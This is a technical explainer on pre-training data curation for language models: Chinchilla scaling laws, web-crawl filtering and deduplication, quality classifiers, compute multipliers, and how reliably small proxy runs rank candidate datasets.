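# Choosing pre-training data: what scaling laws show about when filtering, selection and mixture tuning help

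## Background: training data, compute and scaling laws

A large language model is a program that continues text. The first stage of building one is pre-training, in which developers run a very large body of text, most of it from the web, through the model and repeatedly adjust the model to better predict each next piece of text from what came before. Raw web text mixes encyclopaedia articles and lecture notes with advertisements, navigation menus and many copies of the same legal notice, so developers rarely use it unchanged. They discard part of it, favour part of it, and decide how much to draw from each source. Curation covers all of these choices. Developers usually curate to get a better model from the same amount of computing, but they also do it to keep a model from learning about a dangerous subject or to influence the values it expresses.

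### Tokens, parameters, loss and compute

A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model is a fixed formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. At every position in the text, it produces a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) used a vocabulary for which giving every token equal probability yields a loss of about 10.8. Their best model trained on a 670-million-token sample of raw web text reached 3.37, equivalent to choosing among about 29 equally likely tokens (e^3.37 ≈ 29). Researchers usually measure held-out loss, the loss on text kept out of training, because a model can do well on its training text by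 memorising it.

The size of the computing bill depends mainly on two numbers, the parameter count N and the number of training tokens D. To make a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which is two floating-point operations (FLOP). Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice that, another four. Total compute is therefore

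C = 6ND

This approximation is a good one. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted the operations in detail for models from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got between 0.99 and 1.10 times the approximate figure. One standard run in *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a public contest for training datasets, trains a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens. That takes 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 3,700 hours on a single Nvidia H100 processor.

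An epoch is one full pass over a dataset. A run of two epochs uses every token twice and pays for it twice.

### The Chinchilla law

For a given compute budget C, a developer can train a larger model or train for longer. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. They advised using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on 1.8 times as many tokens.

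Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the analysis with over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and reached a different conclusion. The earlier team had used the same learning-rate schedule for runs of every length, which understated how well the short runs could do. When Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to each run, they found that model size and training tokens should grow at about the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as an older model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

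The formula that they fitted to their runs now bears the smaller model's name:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having too few tokens. The constants come from the fit.

The constants in the original paper (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28) are wrong because the fitting software stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs from a figure in the paper and showed that the published constants fit them badly. Those constants also imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla was trained with 20. The corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which imply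 a best ratio of about 20. B remains very uncertain, with a standard error more than half its value.

Holding 6ND fixed and minimising L gives the condition αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Since α and β are nearly equal, the best split of a budget is one in which the two kinds of extra loss come out about the same size. Putting four runs into the corrected formula shows this:

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOP) | Extra loss, model size | Extra loss, data | Predicted loss |
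|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model at the best ratio | 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 | 1.2 × 10^20 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | about 1 | 5.0 × 10^23 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 2.02 |

The last row only illustrates the arithmetic, because Meta trained Llama 3 on different text with a different tokenizer. Halving the data term in this formula takes nearly seven times as many tokens, so returns to data diminish steeply.

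### Compute-optimal, overtrained and data-constrained runs

A run is compute-optimal when its N and D give the lowest possible loss for its compute budget C. Developers often depart from this on purpose. The compute needed to produce each answer is proportional to the model's size, so a developer who expects heavy use will prefer a smaller model trained on many more tokens, which is called an overtrained model. Llama 3 8B had about 1,875 tokens per parameter, according to figures collected in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). By the formula, it took somewhat more compute to train than Chinchilla and reached a slightly higher loss, but it has about a ninth of the parameters and so takes less compute to run. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) adds the compute spent on use to the scaling law and also favors small models with long training. It gives evidence that the usual fit overstates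 the benefit of extra data in very long runs, so the 0.03 in the table is probably too low.

A run is data-constrained when it needs more tokens than the chosen dataset holds. The developer then has to repeat data, find more, or stop early. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while the compute used for pre-training grows fourfold. The compute-optimal number of tokens rises with roughly the square root of compute, so at that rate it doubles every year while the supply barely grows. Filtering shrinks the dataset, so developers who filter run short of data sooner.

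### What the law leaves out

D in the Chinchilla law is a count of tokens. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) defines it as the number of fresh tokens, each used once. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, point out that this definition limits the law's use once a run repeats its data. The formula also has no term for the content of the tokens, so a billion tokens of textbooks lower the predicted loss by the same amount as a billion tokens of casino advertising.

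Hoffmann and colleagues had some grounds for leaving the content of the data out of their scaling law. They repeated one of their analyses on C4, a cleaned web dataset, and on computer code from GitHub, and the best split of compute between model size and data was close to even both times. They concluded that their results do not depend on the dataset as long as training stays within one epoch. But this finding is about how to divide a compute budget, and two datasets with the same best split can still produce models of very different quality. The best split may also depend on data quality, since Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which it involved fewer tokens per parameter for higher-quality data. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) starts from a premise that all data curation shares in some form, that a billion good tokens may be worth far more than a billion noisy ones, and adds an explicit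 quality parameter to the scaling law.

### Filtering, model-aware selection and mixture tuning

Filtering applies a rule or a classifier to each document in a pool (all the text from which training data are drawn) and discards those that fail. One widely used rule drops any document with fewer than two occurrences of common English words such as "the", "of" and "with". A page that is just a parts list fails this rule.

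Model-aware selection uses a language model to choose training data. Li and colleagues tried a simple version. They trained a small model of 154 million parameters on Wikipedia, books and scientific papers, computed its loss on web documents, and kept those with low loss. A low loss suggests that a document resembles the text the model was trained on.

Mixture tuning sets the proportion of training tokens that comes from each source. For Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues drew 45% of the tokens from a large web collection, 30% from books, 10% from C4, 10% from news, 4% from GitHub and 1% from Wikipedia. Because the sources differ greatly in size, these proportions also determine how often each one repeats. The training run of 1.4 trillion tokens went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered only about a fifth of the news.

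### From a web crawl to a training set

Most open datasets start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Li and colleagues used everything in it from before 2023, a total of 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens. The pages are HTML, so dataset builders have to choose software to separate the text from the markup and menus. In tests with 1.4-billion-parameter models, re-extracting the text with a stricter tool instead of using Common Crawl's own text files raised the average score over 22 benchmark tasks from 20.7 to 24.1, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

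Their pipeline next applies rules from RefinedWeb, an earlier open dataset. A document must be in English, not be too repetitive, contain ordinary function words, and pass several similar tests. Deduplication then removes copies and near-copies. Finally, a small classifier scores each remaining document by its similarity to examples that the designers chose as good, and the pipeline keeps the top 10%. The resulting dataset, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens.

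Mohri and colleagues ran the same filters on their 670-million-token random sample of the crawl and measured the retained share, the percentage of tokens that each one keeps:

| Filter applied to the raw sample | Retained share | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| English filter alone | 28.2% | 189 million |
| Repetition filter alone | 45.3% | 304 million |
| Stop-word filter alone | 50.4% | 338 million |
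| All RefinedWeb rules | 13% | 87 million |
| Full DCLM-Baseline pipeline | 2.1% | 14 million |

The filters remove much of the same text. If the three single filters removed text independently, together they would leave about 6% of it, but the RefinedWeb set, which includes all three and more, leaves 13%. The English filter removes the most text of any single filter, so much of what this pipeline discards is text in other languages, regardless of its quality.

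The shares of tokens kept are a little lower on the full crawl. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports 24 trillion tokens after filtering with the RefinedWeb rules, which is 10% of the crawl. DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion tokens are 1.6% of the crawl, which Mohri and colleagues round to about 1%. Duplicates may explain part of the difference, since a larger sample contains proportionally more of them.

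### The compute multiplier

Researchers often express the gain from a better dataset as a reduction in compute. If a developer needs compute C₁ to reach a certain performance with the old dataset and C₂ with the new one, the new dataset's compute multiplier is C₁/C₂. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports that selecting documents that resemble benchmark questions gives a multiplier of 2.1 over DCLM-Baseline and 4.7 over unfiltered data. A multiplier of 2.1 means reaching the baseline's performance with a little under half of its compute. Such figures depend on the baseline. "Unfiltered" in this paper means a pool that had already been lightly filtered, whereas Mohri and colleagues use it to mean the raw crawl.

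If each token of the better dataset is equivalent to q ordinary tokens, the data term in the Chinchilla formula becomes B/(qD)^β. Since 6N(qD) = qC, training on the better dataset with a compute budget of C gives the same loss as training on ordinary data with a budget of qC. The multiplier is therefore a constant q, and the better dataset gives a lower loss at every budget.

That reasoning holds only if the dataset never runs out. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 3.8 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline are enough for a model of 190 billion parameters, which takes about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Mohri and colleagues put the largest pre-training runs near 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A compute-optimal run of that size would use about 41 trillion tokens, which is about eleven passes over DCLM-Baseline but only a sixth of the raw crawl. Developers have other data sources that ease the shortage, but they also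 overtrain, which makes it worse. A strict filter raises the value of each token but leaves fewer unique tokens, and which effect matters more can change as the compute budget grows.

Developers hope that the datasets that do best at small compute will also do best at large compute, because comparing many datasets is only practical in small runs. The evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues found that datasets ranked in much the same order for 400-million-parameter models as for 7-billion-parameter ones. However, *InfoLaw* (2026), which fits a scaling law to mixtures of text of different quality, predicts that higher-quality data works better at small compute budgets and more diverse data at large ones. In experiments by Mohri and colleagues, the raw crawl eventually outperformed the data from every filter they tried.

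## Comparing datasets: what curation does to the scaling curve, and what small runs can predict

Training loss is an unreliable way to compare candidate datasets, because it depends on how predictable the text is as well as on how much the model has learned. A model trained on a million copies of one legal notice would reach a training loss near zero but learn nothing except that notice. To a lesser degree, a filter that removes garbled pages, or keeps only text that resembles Wikipedia, also leaves text that is easier to predict, so the training loss falls whether or not the model has improved.

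Measuring every model's held-out loss on the same text makes the losses comparable. *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 datasets this way, using held-out web pages and 16 kinds of English text from the Pile, an open collection of books, papers, patents and other sources. These losses only show how well each dataset prepares a model for that particular text.

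They do not show how well the model will do on something else. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, took more than 6,000 checkpoints (saved copies of models at various stages of training) and plotted each one's loss on one text against its loss on another. For any one training dataset, the points fell close to a smooth curve:

L_y = K(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are the losses on the two texts, E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models trained on that dataset could reach on them, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the model's size, the optimiser settings or even the architecture, from a transformer to Mamba, hardly moved the curve, but changing the training data moved it a lot. So two models with the same loss on web text will probably do about equally well on benchmark questions if they were trained on the same data, but they may not if they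 were trained on different data. A developer who cares about benchmark questions has to measure loss on those questions.

### From benchmark loss to a compute multiplier

Accuracy is closer to what developers want than loss is, but it is a poor measure for small models because they can only guess at hard questions, so they score about the same whatever they trained on. Loss on the correct answer is more sensitive. In one set of runs by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, Mamba models never did better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, but their loss on the correct answers still followed the curve.

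Researchers therefore often predict accuracy in two stages. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, which ranks documents by similarity to benchmark questions, uses a version of this method from Meta's work on Llama 3.

The first stage predicts loss from scale. The researchers train models of several sizes on several amounts of each dataset and compute the bits per byte of the correct benchmark answers. This is the loss in base-2 logarithms, divided by the text's length in bytes instead of tokens so that models with different tokenizers can be compared. If tokens average 4.5 bytes, a loss of 2.5 nats per token is 0.80 bits per byte. The researchers fit the Chinchilla formula to these values.

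The second stage predicts accuracy from loss. Accuracy stays near the guessing rate while bits per byte are high, climbs as they fall, and then levels off, so the researchers fit an S-shaped curve:

Acc(L) = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the guessing rate, a + b is the ceiling, L₀ is the halfway point and k sets the steepness.

The compute multiplier is the ratio of the compute budgets the two datasets need to reach the same target accuracy. For each dataset, the second curve gives the bits per byte needed for that accuracy, and the first gives the least compute that reaches those bits per byte.

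Both stages need a separate fit for each dataset. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* found that the relationship between loss and accuracy varied significantly with the pool, the selection method and the strictness of the filter. An S-curve fitted on one dataset can therefore give wrong accuracy predictions for another.

The chain is also fragile in the middle of the S-curve, where accuracy changes fastest. If accuracy runs from 25% to 100% and k is 20, an error of 0.02 bits per byte near the halfway point moves the predicted accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) used this method to predict how a model trained with 10^23 FLOP would do on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The S-curve fitted well, but the first stage's prediction of bits per byte was slightly off. Because the model was close to the steepest part of the curve,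 this small error became a large error in accuracy.

### Shift, slope and floor

A single multiplier describes a better dataset completely only if the multiplier is the same at every scale. Whether it is depends on how the dataset changes the curve. Write the loss of the best model that a compute budget C can buy as

L(C) = E + kC^(−γ)

where E is the floor, and kC^(−γ) is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove. (The k here has nothing to do with the steepness of the S-curve.) Curation can lower the coefficient k, which shifts the curve down. It can raise the exponent γ, which makes the curve steeper. Or it can lower the floor E.

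The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives 0.050 as the exponent Kaplan and colleagues found for loss against compute. With an exponent this small, even a modest reduction in loss takes much more compute. If a new dataset has the same exponent but a coefficient 5% lower, matching its loss with the old dataset takes m times the compute, where m^(−0.05) = 0.95. This gives m = 0.95^(−20), or about 2.8. The original amount of compute cancels out of the equation, so the multiplier is the same at every scale.

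If the exponent rises from 0.05 to 0.055 instead, and the two curves meet at a budget C₀, the multiplier is (C/C₀)^0.1. This is about 1.6 at 100 times C₀ and 2.5 at 10,000 times C₀. Below C₀ it is less than 1, so the dataset that is better at large budgets looks worse in small experiments.

Suppose the old dataset's reducible loss is 1 at C₀ and the new dataset lowers the floor by 0.02. The new dataset's loss is always 0.02 lower, but this gap becomes a larger share of the old dataset's reducible loss as that loss shrinks, so the multiplier grows.

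| Change to the curve | Multiplier at C₀/100 | At C₀ | At 100 C₀ | At 10,000 C₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient 5% lower | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Exponent 0.055 instead of 0.05 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Floor lower by 0.02 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

These multipliers are very sensitive to the exponent, so the same measured gap in loss can give quite different multipliers depending on the assumed curve. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law with no floor, which makes a curve that flattens towards a floor look shallower. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the reducible loss falls as about C^(−0.18), since the exponent for compute-optimal runs is αβ/(α + β). At that exponent, a 5% lower coefficient is worth only 1.3 times the compute.

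It may seem odd that curation can change the floor at all, since part of the unpredictability of text is beyond any model. But when the training text differs from the test text, the floor has a second part. Ardalani and colleagues give the approximation

E ≈ H + KL

where H is the entropy of the test text (its own unpredictability) and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the training text's statistics are from the test text's. Curation cannot change H, but it can bring the training text closer to the test text or take it further away. A dataset can therefore have a lower floor on one benchmark and a higher floor on another.

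### How filters change the fitted constants

To find out which of these changes happen, Ardalani and colleagues built their 23 datasets from English web text in Common Crawl. They filtered 14 of them in various ways, including deduplication. For the other nine, they had a language model rewrite the text and, in most cases, mixed the result with the original. They trained over 100 models on each dataset, more than 2,000 in all, with up to 8 billion parameters, and fitted the Chinchilla formula separately to each dataset's results.

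All five constants changed with the data, often with opposing effects on the loss. In one set of fits, removing pages with offensive content raised α from 0.26 to 0.44, so the loss fell faster as models grew. But it also raised A more than sixfold, which on its own increases the loss at every model size. β fell from 0.23 to 0.18, so the loss fell more slowly as data was added, but B also fell by more than half, which on its own lowers the loss. Across the filtered datasets, A and α tended to rise and fall together (rank correlation 0.88, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones), and so did B and β (0.96). Some of this correlation is probably an artefact of fitting a curve over a limited range. At 1 billion parameters, for example, raising α by 0.05 and multiplying A by 2.8 leaves A/N^α unchanged.

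Because the exponents differ, the fitted curves often cross. The dataset with the lowest loss at small scale is then not the best one at large scale, so Ardalani and colleagues advise developers to compare whole curves instead of single small experiments. The best dataset also depended on whether parameters, tokens or compute were limited. The exponents are also hard to predict from the text. In these fits, α fell from 0.44 to 0.39 after garbled pages were removed, although some theories tie the exponents to the complexity of the data, which suggests that removing those pages should steepen the curve.

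The best split of compute between model size and training tokens also changed. Under the Chinchilla formula, the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best number of tokens as C^(α/(α+β)). For the starting dataset, these exponents were 0.48 and 0.52, close to the even split that Hoffmann and colleagues found. Removing offensive pages changed them to 0.30 and 0.70, so the best use of a thousand times more compute would be about 8 times the parameters and 127 times the tokens. At the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B, the best number of tokens per parameter differed between datasets by a factor of up to 182.

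That last figure is hard to reconcile with the results of Hoffmann and colleagues, who found nearly the same split for web text and computer code. It is also a very long extrapolation. The runs on the filtered datasets used at most 8 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, and training Llama 3.1 405B took about 20,000 times as much compute.

The fitted floors are another reason for caution. Ardalani and colleagues found that in 59% of 299 pairs of training and test sets, the fit put the floor, E, below 0.1. This is implausible because it would mean a large enough model could predict the text almost perfectly. Even when the test text came from the same source as the training text, the fit could determine E only with runs of at least 2 billion parameters and 5 billion tokens. Adding a penalty that pulled E towards a theoretical estimate cut the share of implausible floors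 to 3.3%, and the filters still differed in the other constants. This is good evidence that filters change more than one constant, but it doesn't make the exact values, or projections far beyond the largest run, reliable.

The multipliers for deduplication need the same caution. Removing exact duplicates left 83% of the text and, according to the fitted curves, cut the compute needed by a factor of 100. Removing near-duplicates as well cut it by a further factor of 10, but the total saving is given as a factor of 300, not 1,000, possibly because the ratios come from different points on curves that are not parallel. The high losses implied by the fitted constants are harder to explain. For a model of 1 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens, the constants give a loss of about 8.3 before exact deduplication and 5.7 after it, whereas the corrected Chinchilla formula gives about 2.5.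 A larger vocabulary and unfamiliar test text could explain part of the gap, but these constants are a weak basis for a hundredfold multiplier. It is safer to conclude that deduplication helped more than the reduction in volume would suggest.

### Scaling laws with a quality term

A simpler approach is to keep one set of constants for all datasets and add a number for quality. *Scaling Laws Revisited* proposes

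L(N, D, Q) = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ)

where Q is 1 for perfectly clean data and smaller for worse data, and γ (a different constant from the compute exponent above) sets how much quality matters. To fit it, the researchers took text from C4 and damaged it on purpose. They picked a share of the documents, from none to half, and replaced half of the tokens in each with random ones. Q was the share left intact. They trained one small model design on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens at seven levels of quality, three times each, which makes 63 runs.

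The fit gave β = 0.396, γ = 0.401, B = 1,442 and a floor of 3.44. The floor includes the A/N^α term because the model size was fixed. With 1 billion tokens, these constants predict a loss of 3.83 for clean text and 3.96 when half the documents are damaged. A parallel experiment on translation gave a lower γ of 0.173.

The paper concludes from γ being below 1 that models are robust to moderate corruption. But γ alone does not determine how much data the damage costs. Setting B/(D^β Q^γ) equal to B/D_eff^β, where D_eff is the equivalent number of clean tokens, gives

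D_eff = D × Q^(γ/β)

For language modelling, γ/β is 1.01, so a dataset with half its documents damaged is equivalent to a clean dataset with almost exactly half as many tokens. The damaged documents therefore contributed almost nothing. In translation, the ratio is 0.69, and the half-damaged dataset is equivalent to a clean one with 62% as many tokens.

An earlier attempt used measurements of real text instead of deliberate damage. Chang, Paltenghi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Parameter-Constrained Language Models with Quality Data*, replaced D with a number of "effective tokens":

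D_q = D × exp(c₁ × diversity + c₂ × syntheticity)

Diversity is the compressed size of the text divided by its original size, since repetitive text compresses well. Syntheticity is high when Llama 2, an existing language model, predicts the text well. Chang and colleagues fitted a formula that uses both measures to the benchmark accuracy of over 200 models with 25 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and the predicted and actual accuracies had a correlation of 0.83. They seem to have measured that correlation on the same runs they used for the fit, so it is a weak test.

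The fitted constants also look unlikely to hold elsewhere. With c₁ at −12.8, less diverse text counts for more, so text that compresses to 40% of its original size would be worth nearly twice as many tokens as text that compresses to 45%. The models also went through their data about 9 to 48 times, so the fit mixes the effects of quality and repetition.

Both formulas represent a dataset by one factor that multiplies its tokens, so two datasets rank the same at every scale as long as neither runs out. If that were true in general, small runs would be enough to choose a dataset. The experiment with damaged text supports this, because the loss from damage followed the same pattern at all three dataset sizes. But random tokens contain no information, whereas a real low-quality page often covers something the better pages do not. The shifting exponents that Ardalani and colleagues found in real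 web text suggest that one factor is not enough.

### How well small runs predict large ones

Developers usually choose between datasets using small proxy runs. They either train one small model per dataset and pick the dataset whose model performs best, or train models of several sizes on each dataset and extrapolate each scaling curve. Li and colleagues used the single-size method to develop DCLM-Baseline.

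Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches in *DataDecide*. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. Each run used 100 tokens per parameter, except that below 1 billion parameters they stopped the runs with the second and third seeds after 25% of the compute budget. They then checked how often the smaller models' results correctly predicted which of two datasets would give the higher average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at 1 billion parameters.

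Ranking the 25 datasets with 150-million-parameter models identified the better dataset in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. That is good accuracy for about 2% of the compute of the full-size runs, but it still means that around 60 of the 300 pairs were ranked wrongly. Presumably most of these were pairs of datasets that performed similarly, so choosing the worse one would make little difference.

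Magnusson and colleagues tried eight extrapolation methods, including the two-stage fit, and none beat single-size ranking for the same compute. In principle, extrapolation should have an advantage because it can predict when two curves will cross. The curves did seem to cross frequently, but real crossings were hard to distinguish from noise, and fitting errors may have cancelled out any gain from extrapolating.

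How well small runs predicted the order of the datasets depended heavily on the measure used. On two sets of programming problems, small models' accuracy was useless for this purpose, but the probability they assigned to the correct answer predicted the order about 80% of the time. Measures of this kind made five benchmarks more than 80% predictable from runs using 0.01% of the target compute. Closer to the target scale, accuracy predicted the order better. For two mathematics benchmarks, predictions stayed near chance with either measure. In general, a benchmark is useful for comparing datasets when the differences between datasets are large relative to the differences between seeds.

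Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, point to a different source of error. Comparisons like these use the same recipe for setting the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters) on every dataset. But developers who train a large model tune these settings to the data they have chosen, so they need to know which dataset is best after tuning. A comparison with fixed settings may give a different answer.

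Wang and colleagues trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM-Baseline and on a version with stricter removal of repetitive text. DCLM-Baseline gave better held-out loss and benchmark scores at one ordinary learning rate, but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one.

Their explanation starts from a single training step. If g is the gradient of the training loss (the direction in which it rises fastest), g_val is the gradient of the held-out loss, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the held-out loss and η is the learning rate, then the step changes the held-out loss by about

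−η(g_val · g) + ½η²(gᵀHg)

The first term measures how well the training text pushes the model in the direction that lowers loss on the test text. The second depends on the curvature of the loss and grows with the square of the learning rate. At ordinary learning rates, the second term can be large enough to reverse the ranking of two datasets, but it is negligible at very low ones.

Wang and colleagues propose training proxy models at a learning rate of 10^(−5) to 10^(−6), instead of the usual 3 × 10^(−4) or so. The resulting models are poor, but only their ranking matters. They tested the idea on 23 datasets, including ten mixtures of sources, with larger models of up to 1 billion parameters tuned separately for each dataset. At the usual learning rates, the rank correlation between the proxy models and the larger tuned models was below 0.75, and choosing a dataset from the top of the proxy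 ranking could raise held-out loss by more than 0.25. At very low learning rates, the correlation rose above 0.92.

The two studies agree more closely than they may appear to. If the datasets' scores roughly follow a bell curve, ranking 80% of pairs correctly corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.8, close to what Wang and colleagues found for ordinary practice. On the same assumption, a correlation of 0.92 means ranking about 88% of pairs correctly, so the low learning rate is a worthwhile improvement that needs no extra compute.

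With a very low learning rate, however, the ranking mostly reflects how similar each dataset is to the test text, as Wang and colleagues explain. If the test text is a poor stand-in for what the developer wants, the proxy runs will consistently favour the wrong dataset. The proof that the method preserves the order of datasets covers only random-feature models, a simple type of network in which most of the parameters stay fixed.

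Neither study comes close to the scale of the largest models. The biggest runs in *DataDecide* used about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/700,000 of the compute used in the largest pre-training runs.

### Signs of an untrustworthy comparison

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, make the general point that small runs alone can never establish that a result carries over to large ones. Only runs at a larger scale can check that. Proxy runs have a good record at predicting the loss of a bigger model trained on the same data, in one case with a thousandth of the compute. The record is worse when the data changes, and several studies have found that a scaling law for model and dataset size stops holding when the mix of training text does. A comparison of datasets depends on exactly this weaker kind of prediction, so the details of how it was done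 matter. Some things should make a reader suspicious:

- The gap is no bigger than the noise. Magnusson and colleagues found that, for some datasets, scores on most tasks varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points, even at 1 billion parameters. With three runs per dataset, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a one-point lead means very little.
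- The test text comes from the same source as one of the candidates, or has passed through the same filter.
- All the runs use one learning rate, and nobody has checked whether the order survives a slightly different one. Ardalani and colleagues used a single peak learning rate for every dataset and every model size, so some of their crossings may have this cause.
- A compute multiplier comes without the budget at which it applies, or applies to a budget thousands of times larger than the biggest run.
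- The small runs never use up the data. A proxy run on 100 billion tokens sees less than 3% of DCLM-Baseline, while a large run may have to go through it several times. The proxy run then shows the benefit of a strict filter and none of the cost. Wang and colleagues limit their method to single-epoch training for this reason, and say that designing good proxy runs for repeated data is an open problem.
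- The researchers fitted their curves to every run they had. Holding back the largest one and predicting its result beforehand is a cheap test, and a method that fails it at ten times the proxy's compute is unlikely to work at a thousand times.

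## Scoring documents by quality or by likeness to a target

A web crawl holds too many documents for people to read, and scoring them all with a large model would take a lot of compute, so developers usually filter with a small classifier trained on examples of good text. These examples define what counts as quality, so a filter trained on one set can improve model abilities that a filter trained on another set leaves unchanged or damages.

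### How to build a quality filter

The developer first collects a good set of positive examples, a few thousand to a few million documents of a kind that seems good. The negative examples are documents taken at random from the pool without checking their quality, so a few will be excellent. The classifier learns to tell the two groups apart, then gives every document in the pool a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the document came from the good set. The developer chooses what share of the pool to keep and discards the documents with the lowest scores.

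*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the language model GPT-3, describes an early filter of this kind. Its positive examples were Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText, a set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. For each document, the developers drew a random number from a Pareto distribution with parameter α and kept the document if the number was larger than 1 minus its score. Unlike a fixed threshold, this lets a little low-scored text through. In the software they used, a document with score s is kept with probability (2 − s)^(−α). If α is 8, a page with a score of 1 is always kept, one with a score of 0.5 is kept about 1 time in 26, and one with a score of 0 is kept 1 time in 256.

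The DCLM-Baseline filter applies a hard threshold to scores from fastText, a fast classifier that works from words and short word sequences. According to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, its positive examples came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and OpenHermes-2.5, a synthetic dataset for training AI assistants. The negative examples came from the crawl after filtering with the RefinedWeb rules. FastText beat several more elaborate methods, including having a language model rate the documents. Li and colleagues chose the positive examples by comparing the benchmark scores that different candidates produced, so the filter's definition of quality was already indirectly tied to benchmarks.

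### What the score measures

Let p_good(x) be the probability of document x in the good set and p_crawl(x) its probability in the crawl. If the classifier sees equal numbers of both and makes the best possible use of them, its score is

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_crawl(x)) = r/(1 + r), where r = p_good(x)/p_crawl(x)

The score rises with r, so the filter ranks documents by this ratio. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out that this differs from ranking them by likeness to the good set. A document scores high if it is much more common in the good set than in the crawl, so even text that is typical of the good set gets a mediocre score if it is also common in the crawl.

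An invented example shows what follows. Suppose the pool contains four kinds of page:

| Kind of page | Share of good set | Share of crawl | Ratio r | Share after keeping the top 33.5% | Share after keeping the top 3.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prose | 60% | 30% | 2 | 90% | 0% |
| Worked answers | 30% | 3% | 10 | 9% | 86% |
| Derivations | 10% | 0.5% | 20 | 1% | 14% |
| Everything else | 0% | 66.5% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

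The looser filter removes the junk and brings the data closer to the good set, lowering the Kullback–Leibler divergence from 1.41 to 0.31. The stricter filter also removes the plain prose, which makes up most of the good set, so the divergence becomes infinite. A model trained on what is left would predict the good set as a whole poorly, although it might be very good at answering questions.

Importance sampling draws documents with probability proportional to r instead of applying a threshold. In this example, it would reproduce the good set's 60/30/10 split.

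### Better benchmark scores, worse loss on the good set

Nait Saada and colleagues found the same pattern in real data from RedPajama-V2, a web collection of 32 trillion tokens. They represented each document by an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for similar texts, and trained a simple classifier on the embeddings. They then trained 350-million-parameter models on data filtered with varying strictness, always keeping enough text to avoid repetition.

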